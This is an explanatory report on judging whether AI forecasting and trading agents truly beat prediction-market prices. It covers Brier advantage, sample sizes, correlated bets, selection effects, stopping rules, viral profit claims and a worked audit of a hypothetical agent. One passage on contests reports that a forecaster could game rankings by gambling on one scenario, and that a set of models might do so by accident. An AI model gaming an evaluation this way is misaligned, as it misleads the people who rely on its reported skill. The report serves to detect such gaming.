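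A good score from an agent that isn't shown the market price doesn't prove that it knows anything traders don't, because it gets full credit for working out information already reflected in the price. Withholding the price also becomes harder once the agent can search the web, because news articles often quote betting odds. Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models may look for prediction markets without being told to.

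Scoring against the price sets the copier's score to zero, which makes it easy to see which agents beat the market. But it doesn't change the ranking if all agents answer the same questions, because the evaluator subtracts each agent's Brier score from the same number. With a market score of 0.077, agents that score 0.077, 0.085 and 0.095 have advantages of 0, −0.008 and −0.018. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) compared the two rankings on 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found them identical every time. A copier therefore still ranks above every agent with a worse Brier score than the market's, including agents that have useful information.

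An evaluator can look for that knowledge by blending the forecast with the price. In the example, averaging the overconfident forecaster's probabilities with the price gives 0.70 for the likelier half and 0.50 for the rest, which lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.23. Blending in any share of the uninformed forecaster's probabilities gives a less accurate forecast than the price alone. The evaluator should choose the share on earlier questions and test the blend on later ones, because a share chosen to fit a set of questions will almost always look helpful on that set.

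*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* uses a more formal version of this test on 370,972 forecasts from July 2024 to May 2026. It fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price, adds a language model's forecast, and measures how much the fit improves, after correcting for the improvement that any extra variable would produce by chance. The average gain was about 0.001 in log score, which is equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1%, such as from 60% to 60.06%. Newer language models did no better than older ones.

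For superforecasters, the same measure gave a gain of about 0.09, which would raise 60% to roughly 66%. The test can therefore detect useful information when a forecaster has it. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in one round. The paper is also self-published, by a group that calls itself Vaticinus Research and builds its own forecasting systems.

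Most of the forecasts in that test came from models that ForecastBench ran with simple prompts. Outside developers' systems, which can do research, seemed to add somewhat more, but the paper calls this result fragile. On a set of 322 heavily traded markets, Bridgewater's system was less accurate than the price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the price alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that blending improved predictions of which words executives would say on company earnings calls, when the model received relevant documents. So a model that does research may add information that is missing from the price, even if it is less accurate than the price overall.

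The blending test is too noisy to rank individual models. When the Vaticinus researchers split the questions at random and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings were almost unrelated, while rankings by Brier score agreed closely. A forecast can also pass the test by correcting a general pricing bias. An agent that lowers every Yes price in single-name markets by four points might improve the blend without knowing anything about the people involved. Using the recalibrated price from the section on longshots would remove most of that gain.

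### Old prices and prices from other exchanges

An agent can appear to beat the market if the evaluator's price is out of date. On 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, the price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, and the price from about ten days earlier had 0.0843. An agent that copied the newer price would have beaten the older price by 0.0076 without any judgement of its own.

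The evaluator should therefore record the price when the agent submits its forecast, not when the question is issued. Foresight Arena comes close to this by using the price at the deadline, since its standard agent starts work no more than ten minutes before then. An agent that submits a day early faces a harder comparison, because the deadline price may reflect another day's news.

An agent can also beat a market price without any information of its own by copying another exchange's price, even when every price is current. Suppose Kalshi's price is 0.62, Polymarket's is 0.70, and an agent submits 0.70. If the event happens, the agent's Brier score is 0.054 better than Kalshi's and equal to Polymarket's. The agent could also have made money by buying on Kalshi, as the simulated trader in Crane and Strumpf's election study did by following Polymarket's prices. Profit therefore rewards copying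 a better price from another exchange, even though it doesn't reward copying the price on the exchange where the agent trades.

As with bots on Manifold, the remedy is to calculate the agent's advantage over each exchange's price and over bookmakers' odds. The contracts being compared must have the same settlement rules, since a small difference in wording can justify a real difference in price.

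Forecasts can closely match the market price without being copied from it. On ForecastBench, an anonymous top-30 entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would be close to the price on many of those. Dominus also warns that a close match doesn't show how an entry produced its forecasts.

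The evaluator could get a clearer answer from an experiment that asks a model the same question several times, with the true price in some prompts, a price ten points higher in others, and everything else the same. A model that copies the price would raise its forecast by about ten points, one that ignores the price wouldn't change its forecast, and most would probably fall in between. The model would need to work without live search, or it might find the real price.

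## Working out how many bets are enough

Both a profit and a positive Brier advantage can come from luck. The number of bets needed to rule out luck depends on the agent's edge, the gap between an event's true probability and its market price. Small edges require thousands of bets. The number also increases when many bets depend on the same news or when someone reports only the best of many agents.

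### Proving a profit

Suppose an agent bets $1 on Yes in each of many unrelated markets, with no trading costs. The price is always 0.50 and the true chance of Yes is always 0.52. Each bet gains or loses a dollar, so the average profit per bet is 4 cents and the standard deviation is almost exactly $1.

Let μ be the average profit per bet and σ its standard deviation. After n bets, the standard error of the observed average, which measures how far it typically strays from μ by chance, is σ/√n. The evaluator then has to choose two error rates. If an unskilled agent should pass only 5% of the time, the pass mark is 1.645 standard errors above zero. If a skilled agent should pass 80% of the time (80% power), its true average must be another 0.842 standard errors above the pass mark. So μ must be at least 2.487 standard errors, which gives

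n ≥ 6.18 σ²/μ²

For this agent, n is about 3,860. Over that many bets, an unskilled agent's profit averages zero, with a standard deviation of $62, so the pass mark is $102. The skilled agent makes $154 on average.

A dollar bet on Yes has an average profit of (q − b)/b and a variance of q(1 − q)/b², where q is the true chance and b is the price. The b² cancels, leaving

n ≥ 6.18 q(1 − q)/(q − b)²

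| Price | True chance | Average return | Bets needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 4% | 3,860 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 10% | 610 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 20% | 150 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 20% | 1,630 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 2% | 1,140 |

It takes about 150 bets to distinguish an average return of 20% from luck at even odds, and about 1,630 on contracts priced at ten cents, so you can't judge how convincing a return is from its size alone.

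Mixing in longshots makes an edge harder to detect. Suppose the first agent places a tenth of its bets on correctly priced five-cent contracts, where it has no edge. A dollar bet on one of these has a variance of 19, compared with about 1 for a bet at even odds. The agent now needs about 13,350 bets, more than three times as many as before.

### Foresight Arena's rule for the Brier advantage

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did the same calculation for the Brier advantage. On one question, with forecast p and outcome x, the advantage is

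(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)x

Only x is random, and its variance is q(1 − q). The variance of the advantage is therefore 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². If A is the agent's true average advantage, the number of forecasts needed is

n ≥ 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²/A²

They assume even odds (q = 0.5) and a disagreement of 0.15 between forecast and price, which reduces the formula to

n ≥ 0.139/A²

An advantage of 0.02 then takes about 350 forecasts, or 50 of Foresight Arena's seven-question rounds. An advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

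Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend at least 20 rounds before drawing conclusions about rankings. Twenty rounds produce 140 forecasts, which by their own rule is enough to detect an advantage of about 0.03. They expect advantages of 0.01 to 0.03 on heavily traded markets, so 20 rounds would usually be too few.

The short rule works well for an advantage of 0.02, because an exact forecaster who disagrees with the price by 0.15 has an advantage of 0.0225. When an exact forecaster's disagreements are small, the rule greatly overestimates the number of forecasts needed. For example, if the price is 0.50 and the agent correctly forecasts 0.52, its advantage is 0.0004. The short rule then gives about 870,000 forecasts, while the full formula, using the actual disagreement of 0.02, gives about 15,400.

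Under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's own formula, the standard error grows when agents disagree more with the market, although they suggest that it shrinks. Larger disagreements still help an exact forecaster, because doubling the disagreement doubles the standard error but quadruples the advantage. The forecaster then needs only a quarter as many forecasts.

### Why proving a Brier advantage takes four times as many forecasts

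The agent that correctly forecasts 0.52 needs about 15,400 forecasts to prove a positive Brier advantage but only 3,860 bets to prove a profit. Writing d for the disagreement p − b, the earlier formula linking profit to the Brier advantage rearranges to an advantage of

2d(x − b) − d²

The first term is the profit on 2d contracts, and the second is a fixed penalty for moving away from the price. For an exact forecaster, the first term averages 2d², and the penalty halves that expected gain. Because the noise stays the same, the number of forecasts needed quadruples.

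To show a profit, the agent has to show that the true chance is above the price of 0.50. To show a positive Brier advantage, it has to show that the true chance is above 0.51, halfway between the price and its forecast of 0.52. The true chance is 0.52, which is only half as far from 0.51 as from 0.50. Showing a Brier advantage therefore takes as many bets as showing a profit would if the agent paid a fee of one cent per contract.

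Profit therefore tests only the direction of the agent's disagreement with the price, while the Brier advantage also tests its size. If the agent had forecast 0.60, it could still prove a profit with 3,860 bets, but its expected Brier advantage would be −0.006. Testing profit is much faster and is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent has any information beyond the price, but an evaluator who plans to use the agent's probabilities needs the larger sample to test the Brier advantage.

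### Bets that win and lose together

All of these numbers assume independent bets. If an agent makes m bets on each event, and the profits on any two of them have a correlation of r, the number of bets needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With ten bets per event and a correlation of 0.3, the agent needs about 14,300 bets instead of 3,860, spread over 1,430 events. If it buys the same contract ten times and holds it to settlement, the correlation is 1, and it needs 3,860 separate events however often it trades. Correlations can also be negative, as when an agent buys Yes on two rival candidates, so counting contracts can also understate the evidence.

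Shared news can connect events that look unrelated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system forecasting the politics and economics of 2025 from September 2024. Many of the answers, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended on who won the presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both results, but it would have a better chance of coming first if it picked a winner and answered every question as though that candidate had won.

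For example, suppose the election is a coin toss, and each of 1,000 policy questions has an 80% chance of Yes if the Republican wins and a 20% chance if the Democrat wins. The market correctly prices them all at 0.50, and a forecaster gambling on a Republican win answers 0.80 to every one. Its Brier advantage over the market averages 0.09 if the Republican wins and −0.27 if the Democrat wins. After a Republican win, a test that treats the questions as independent puts the advantage about 12 standard errors above zero, even though the sign of the advantage depended on a single coin toss.

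### Resampling by event

A confidence interval can allow for related bets if the evaluator resamples whole events. The evaluator groups all the bets on each event, then draws groups at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new record has as many groups as the original. The evaluator calculates the return on this new record, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the returns as the interval.

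Suppose an agent places ten $1 bets at 50 cents on each of ten events, and all ten bets on an event win or lose together. It wins on seven events and makes a $40 profit, a return of 40%. Resampling single bets gives an interval of about 22% to 58% for the return, while resampling whole events gives −20% to +100%. An unskilled agent would win at least seven of ten even bets about 17% of the time, but at least 70 of 100 independent ones about once in 25,000 attempts.

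With only ten events, the exact limits of such an interval don't mean much. The method also doesn't account for connections between events unless the evaluator puts related events in the same group. In the election example, all 1,000 questions belong in one group, and the evaluator can't estimate the uncertainty by resampling a single group.

Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several separate periods. Each period needs its own forecast dates as well as its own outcome dates, because otherwise the same unresolved election could influence every period.

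### What a Sharpe ratio adds

The Sharpe ratio is μ/σ, so the sample-size formula can also be written as

n ≥ 6.18/S²

where S is the true Sharpe ratio per bet. The leading model in PolyBench had a ratio of 0.02. If that were its true ratio, it would take about 15,500 independent bets to prove a profit, roughly three times the number of markets in the test.

Wang and colleagues report a ratio of 0.42 for Raven-Agent's full trading rule, weighting each trade by its stake. At that ratio, the formula gives a minimum of only 35 trades, and the replay had 42. But unequal stakes reduce the amount of evidence. If five of the 42 trades had accounted for half of the $820 staked, the record would provide about as much evidence as 18 equal bets. (The effective number is the square of the total stake divided by the sum of the squared stakes.) This rule was also the best of the five they tested.

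Paleka and colleagues suggest using risk-adjusted returns to expose forecasters that gamble. This works only if the record includes some of the losses. In the election example, if the Republican won, a gambler that bought Yes at 50 cents on every question would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.75, which looks like steady skill. It would take several periods to reveal the gamble.

Expensive contracts cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent buys 99-cent contracts that have a 98% chance of paying out. It loses about 1% on average, but there is a 36% chance that its first 50 bets all win. If they do, its returns have no variation and its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

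### Picking the best of many agents

If 20 unskilled agents each bet on different events, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a 5% test. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of agents. With 20 agents, the pass mark rises from 1.645 to 2.807 standard errors, and the agent with a two-point edge needs about 8,300 bets instead of 3,860. The correction is stricter than necessary when the agents make similar bets, because they have fewer separate chances to pass by luck.

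Every version the developer tried counts as an attempt, so ten prompts combined with five betting rules make 50 attempts, even if only one appears on the leaderboard. The developer can instead choose the best version on one set of events and test only that version on later events. The ordinary 5% test is then valid, as long as the developer doesn't choose again after seeing the result.

Contests also reward risk-taking. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who structured the answers to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. The winner also favored predictions that few competitors shared, since nobody rises in the ranking by giving the same correct answer as everyone else. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar on purpose, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that they are consistent enough to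 do so. But a group of models with different biases can produce the same result by accident, because the model whose bias fits the period will come first and look better than it is.

### Stopping at a good moment

The test also assumes that the evaluator decided on the number of bets in advance. An unskilled agent has a 5% chance of finishing 3,860 even bets above the $102 pass mark, but about a 10% chance of reaching $102 at some point, because half of the accounts that reach it fall back below it by the end. An evaluator who recalculated the pass mark after every bet, with no end date, would eventually pass every unskilled agent.

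*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) uses methods that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. They treat a gambler's wealth as the measure of evidence. If every bet is fair and the gambler never borrows, the chance that the account ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. This result, called Ville's inequality, means that an unskilled agent has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying its money by 20. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) also connects fair gambles to intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

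The rule is easy to apply to a trading account, and it holds even when the bets are correlated. Suppose the agent with a 52% chance of winning each bet at even odds stakes 4% of its wealth each time, the full Kelly amount. It has a 50% chance of multiplying its money by 20 within about 2,800 bets, and an 80% chance within about 5,400. If it wrongly forecasts a 60% chance and stakes 20%, its account will tend to shrink despite its real edge, so this test would probably not detect that edge.

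The same inequality shows how little a temporary peak proves. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead at its peak on Kalshi but finished with a 20% loss. An unskilled trader has at most an 87% chance of being 15.5% ahead at some point.

Evaluators can also monitor the Brier advantage with a confidence sequence, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values (2024)* defines as a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. Choe and Ramdas calculated a confidence sequence for the difference in Brier scores between FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds were more accurate, but the intervals showed this clearly only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons.

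### Agents that go broke

A skilled agent can run out of money before it has made enough bets to show its skill. If the agent with a 52% chance of winning each bet stakes $1 at a time and starts with K dollars, it eventually goes broke with probability (0.48/0.52)^K. This is 45% if it starts with $10, and less than 2% if it starts with $50. The evaluator should therefore keep stakes small relative to the account, or score the agent's forecasts separately so that the evaluation can continue after the money is gone.

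Leaving bankrupt agents off a leaderboard makes the rest look skilled. If 100 unskilled agents each stake everything on five even bets in a row, about three survive, each with 32 times its original money. The survivors have an average profit of 3,100%, although the full group breaks even on average. A leaderboard should include the bankrupt agents, with a return of −100%.

### A two-month trial

Prediction Arena's 57 days on Kalshi produced about 117 settled positions per model, most of which depended on the same 171 or so daily temperatures. If a model had bet once on each temperature at 50 cents, and all 171 results were independent, it would have needed a true win rate of about 59% to have an 80% chance of passing the test. With a two-point edge, it would need 3,860 temperatures to have the same chance, which would take three and a half years at three a day. Even that is probably too short,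 because a forecaster's errors on consecutive days are often related.

Small differences between the models mean very little in a trial of this size. Grok 4.20 won 51.9% of its settled bets and GPT-5.2 won 48.0%. If each had 117 independent positions, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.9-point difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the rankings from this and other short trials provisional.

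The models sold most of their positions early, so an evaluator might prefer to test the daily changes in their account values. If an account typically moves by 2% a day and the days are independent, luck alone gives its 57-day return a standard deviation of about 15%. A model would then need a gain of roughly 25% to pass.

### A three-day trial

Zhang and colleagues report no significance test for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.02% gain from 76 paper trades in three days. If one standard deviation is five points, the size of the differences they attribute to market movements, the gain is 1.2 standard deviations above zero, well short of the 1.645 needed to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level.

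It was also the best result of ten models. Among ten unskilled accounts with that much variation, at least one would gain 6% or more about 70% of the time. Some of the ten models hardly traded, so this overstates the effect of picking the best result. With four accounts, the number in the paper-trading test, the chance is still about 38%.

The 76 trades also depended on the same three days of news, so making more trades in that time would have added little evidence. Suppose an agent's true average gain is 1% every three days, enough to more than triple its money in a year. With the same five-point standard deviation, it would take about 155 three-day periods, or 15 months, to have an 80% chance of showing that the profit wasn't luck.

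## Checking and reporting a claimed profit

Two stories about AI agents making money on Polymarket spread widely on X in 2026. Neither came with evidence that a reader could check.

### Two viral profits

One post with 4.7 million views claimed a return of 5,860% in two days, according to *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. Wijaya's *Is the "$50 $2,980 Polymarket AI Bot" Real?* quotes what is evidently the same post. Its writer gave an AI $50, told it "pay for yourself or you die", and reported $2,980 after 48 hours. Neither article mentions a Polymarket account where readers could look up the trades.

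An account run by another AI agent was also wrong to reply that the result was impossible. Six winning bets in a row at 50 cents, each with the whole balance, would turn $50 into $3,200 before costs. By Ville's inequality, a bettor with no skill has at most a 1.7% chance of ever multiplying $50 by 59.6. If a thousand such bettors tried, as many as 17 might succeed, and the posts about it would come from them.

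Wijaya built a bot to test the claim. It started with $50 and had $79.88 a day later, which is a gain of about 60%. But the article reports a loss of 24.41%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The other story concerned an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. According to LatestLY's *X User Says OpenClaw AI Agent Helped Him Turn USD 12,000 Into*, the agent woke its owner at 3:47 one morning in March and asked for permission to put $12,000 into six markets that would settle within 90 minutes. News from Asia and Europe had supposedly decided the outcomes while American traders slept. The owner typed "yes" and went back to bed. NDTV reports that he woke up to a profit of $43,800, but LatestLY's headline gives $43,800 as the final balance.

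At the story's prices of 15 to 31 cents, $12,000 buys between about 38,700 and 80,000 contracts, so the final balance could have been either $43,800 or $55,800. Consistent arithmetic is weak evidence that the story is true, since anyone inventing it could have made the numbers fit.

The story's example of news the agent exploited, Japanese interest-rate decisions, is easier to check. The agent had been running for nine days when the story appeared on March 16. The Bank of Japan had met on January 22 and 23, and its next meeting began on March 18, according to CME Group. The Government of Nova Scotia (2026) gives March 19 as the date of the next statement. The bank's announcements usually come out between about 10 p.m. and midnight in New York, hours before 3:47 a.m. So none of the six markets can have been about a fresh Japanese rate decision, although the post may have meant it only as an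 example of what the agent could do.

LatestLY rated its own story "Unverified". The post included a link for copying the agent's trades, and several replies accused its writer of trying to earn referral fees.

Even a video of a winning bet may be fake. The Wall Street Journal investigation *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket* (Long, Ostroff and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,105 promotional videos by ten people paid by Polymarket. In 778 of them, the creators appeared to place a bet, always on a copy of the real site. The reporters compared the apparent wins with Polymarket's public trading data and found that at least 69 of the bets would have lost. One creator seemed to win $100,000 by betting that Donald Trump would say "McDonald's" in January. More than 50 real accounts made that bet, and all lost.

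### What a public Polymarket account proves

As that investigation shows, Polymarket's public records can refute a false claim. They list each trade's time, price, quantity and fee, and whether the account was the maker or the taker, as the sample data in Etherscan's *Get Prediction Market Trades by Address* shows. Linking a claim to an account address therefore provides much better evidence than a screenshot. Kalshi has no such public accounts, according to Solana Tracker, a data vendor, so a Kalshi trader would have to share statements from the exchange.

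The records still take some care to read. Polymarket's list of closed positions leaves out losing contracts that a trader still holds, so an auditor who downloads only that list may miss losses. An account's activity list shows deposits, interest, rebates and referral rewards alongside trades, though none of these is betting profit. Polymarket explains that the activity list omits money sent directly between users by default, so an auditor who doesn't request these transfers could count a gift as profit.

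Websites that rank accounts can also introduce errors. *Why a 99% Win Rate on Polymarket trackers is a trap* (2026), an article reposted by MEXC from a company that sells such rankings, explains that some trackers count a single bet on a multi-candidate race as several wins, so ten correct bets can appear as forty or fifty.

A more serious problem is that a genuine account may be one of many. Suppose someone opens 64 accounts with $50 each and finds a market priced at 50 cents. Half the accounts put everything on Yes and the other half on No. The 32 winners then split the same way in another market at that price, and so on. After six rounds, one account has turned $50 into $3,200 without a loss. The owner started with $3,200 in total, so has lost only spreads and fees. Anyone who inspects the surviving account will find six real trades, all of them winners.

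*The "AI Quant Bot" Mirage*, a post by the developer of a Polymarket alert service, reports that a Columbia University study estimated that about 25% of Polymarket's historical volume was probably wash trading, in which the same person is on both sides of a trade. The researchers suggested that users were hoping to qualify for a digital token Polymarket might release (Fortune, 2025). That motive is unrelated to faking profits, but such trading shows that one person can easily control several accounts.

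The public record also can't show who chose the trades. The owner of the OpenClaw agent approved its bets himself, and another owner might reject an agent's worst proposals or place a few bets by hand. An account could run on fixed code that a language model wrote once. An account's owner may also have made the opposite bets on Kalshi, where the public can't see them.

Making a profit isn't unusual. Although more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 US midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, that could still leave many winners to choose from.

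### AI trading as a product

Companies now have commercial reasons to encourage these stories. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade Kalshi's event contracts. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the customer explains a strategy, the agent turns it into fixed rules, and the customer approves the rules before they run. A profit from such an account would be stronger evidence about the customer's strategy than about the AI's forecasts.

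Exchanges benefit too, because bots trade often and exchanges depend on volume, as the Los Angeles Times points out. Polymarket and several cryptocurrency exchanges have made it easier for agents to place orders. Less reputable sellers also use claims of AI profits to attract customers. *The "AI Quant Bot" Mirage* describes a series of posts that all led to copy-trading services on the messaging app Telegram. One post included a screenshot of a portfolio containing 11 million bitcoins, more than half of all that can ever exist. The writer sells a competing service, but anyone can check that number.

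Jake Nesler, a software engineer in the Los Angeles Times article, gave his agent about $30 to bet on Kalshi. It did badly on sports but won about 60% of its trades on the price of Bitcoin, and then it lost all the money. If he had posted his Bitcoin results shortly before that, they would have looked like another success.

### Auditing an invented agent

Suppose a developer says that an agent made $4,200 from 400 bets on Polymarket and won 62% of them. The developer supplies every forecast, price and payout. The agent made forecasts in 360 markets and bought 100 contracts in each on the side it favored. It bet in every market on its list, so it gets no credit for choosing markets. The other 40 bets were arbitrage purchases of 1,000 contracts each. To keep the arithmetic simple, all bets in a price band have the same midpoint.

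| Midpoint of the contract bought | Side | Bets | Won | Gross profit | Spread | Fees | Net profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20¢ | Yes | 60 | 15 | $300.00 | $60.00 | $49.77 | $190.23 |
| 47¢ | Arbitrage | 40 | 20 | $1,200.00 | $400.00 | $499.20 | $300.80 |
| 55¢ | No | 240 | 156 | $2,400.00 | $240.00 | $295.68 | $1,864.32 |
| 90¢ | No | 60 | 57 | $300.00 | $60.00 | $24.57 | $215.43 |
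| Total | | 400 | 248 | $4,200.00 | $760.00 | $869.22 | $2,570.78 |

**Costs.** The developer calculated the $4,200 from midpoint prices. The agent paid one cent more per contract, plus a taker fee at Polymarket's 0.05 rate for elections and sports. These costs belong in the result, as explained in "Counting fees, spreads and shallow markets". They reduce the gross profit by 39%, to $2,570.78.

**Arbitrage.** In 20 races between two candidates, the agent bought Yes on both at 48 cents each. One of them had to win, so each pair of contracts cost 96 cents and paid a dollar. After fees, the agent made $300.80 on these races. The profit is real, but it required no opinion about who would win (see "Separating trading skill from forecasting skill"). Without these trades, the agent's profit is $2,269.98 from 360 bets.

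So far, that still looks like good evidence that the agent could forecast better than the market prices. Each of the 300 No bets was on a different event, but the 60 Yes bets covered only 12 events, with five bets on each that won or lost together. Resampling whole events, as described in "Working out how many bets are enough", gives a 95% interval of roughly $200 to $4,400.

**Mechanical traders.** The agent looks less skilled when the evaluator compares it with a trader that buys 100 No contracts in each of the same 360 markets, at the same times and with the same costs. This trader makes $1,673.58 without reading any of the questions. ("Correcting for overpriced longshots and overpriced Yes contracts" explains why such a rule can make money.) A trader that always buys the more expensive side would make the same bets, because Yes costs less than 50 cents in every market. A trader that chooses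 sides by coin flip would lose about $732 on average, so comparing the agent only with random bets would have made it look very skilled.

The agent and the No trader made identical bets in 300 markets, so their results differ only in the other 60. In those, the agent bought Yes and made $190.23, while the No trader lost $406.17. The agent's $596.40 lead therefore depends on 12 events, of which it won three. If one of those three had gone the other way, the No trader would have finished $403.60 ahead. If each event had a 20% chance, as the prices implied, the agent would win at least three of the 12 about 44% of the time. Resampling the 12 events gives a range for the lead of −$2,400 to +$3,600.

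For a real Polymarket account, an evaluator could calculate comparison traders' profits from public data. Laurier's *How to Get Polymarket Trade Data* describes a free archive of 1.17 billion order-book trades up to April 2026. The evaluator would still have to estimate the spread, because trade records don't include every offer that was available.

**Brier advantage.** The evaluator also has the agent's forecasts and a record of how often similar contracts won before the test began.

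| Price of Yes | Markets | Agent's forecast | Earlier frequency of Yes | Frequency in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 240 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The agent's Brier score is 0.1912 and the market price's is 0.1983, an advantage of 0.0071. The interval for this advantage includes zero, since proving a Brier advantage takes more forecasts than proving a profit. Replacing each price with the earlier frequency gives a baseline score of 0.1922, which cuts the advantage to 0.0010. About 86% of the agent's apparent advantage therefore came from a general pricing bias that anyone could have looked up. Resampling by event gives an interval of about −0.010 to +0.012 for the remaining 0.0010.

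The original $4,200 divides up as follows.

| Part of the claimed profit | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Spread | $760.00 |
| Fees | $869.22 |
| Arbitrage | $300.80 |
| What always buying No would have made | $1,673.58 |
| The agent's lead over that rule | $596.40 |
| Total | $4,200.00 |

The developer can truthfully say that the account made $2,570.78 after trading costs. The record neither supports nor refutes the claim that the agent forecasts better than the market after correcting for a known bias. The agent and the rule disagreed on 12 events. If the lead of $596.40 reflected the agent's true edge, the evaluator would need about 470 such events to have an 80% chance of showing it.

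### What to report

With the following information, another person could repeat the audit:

- Every forecast with the time the agent made it, including forecasts for markets where it didn't bet. A developer who wants to keep forecasts private until the markets settle can publish a code for them in advance, as agents do in Foresight Arena.
- The bid, ask and midpoint at the time of each decision, the price the agent paid, and any orders that failed. In the example, the gap between the midpoint and the price paid was worth $760.
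- The betting rule, the date of any change to it, and every trade that a person chose, approved or blocked.
- All fees, with deposits, transfers, interest, rebates and referral rewards listed separately from trading profit. A claim about running a profitable business should also subtract the cost of running the model.
- Every account, model, prompt and betting rule the developer tried, including the ones that lost everything, along with the start and end dates and whether the developer fixed them in advance.
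- The results of comparison traders in the same markets, using rules chosen before the outcomes were known.
- The number of separate events as well as the number of bets, and intervals from resampling whole events. These should cover the profit, the lead over the best comparison trader, and the Brier advantage over both the market price and the recalibrated price.
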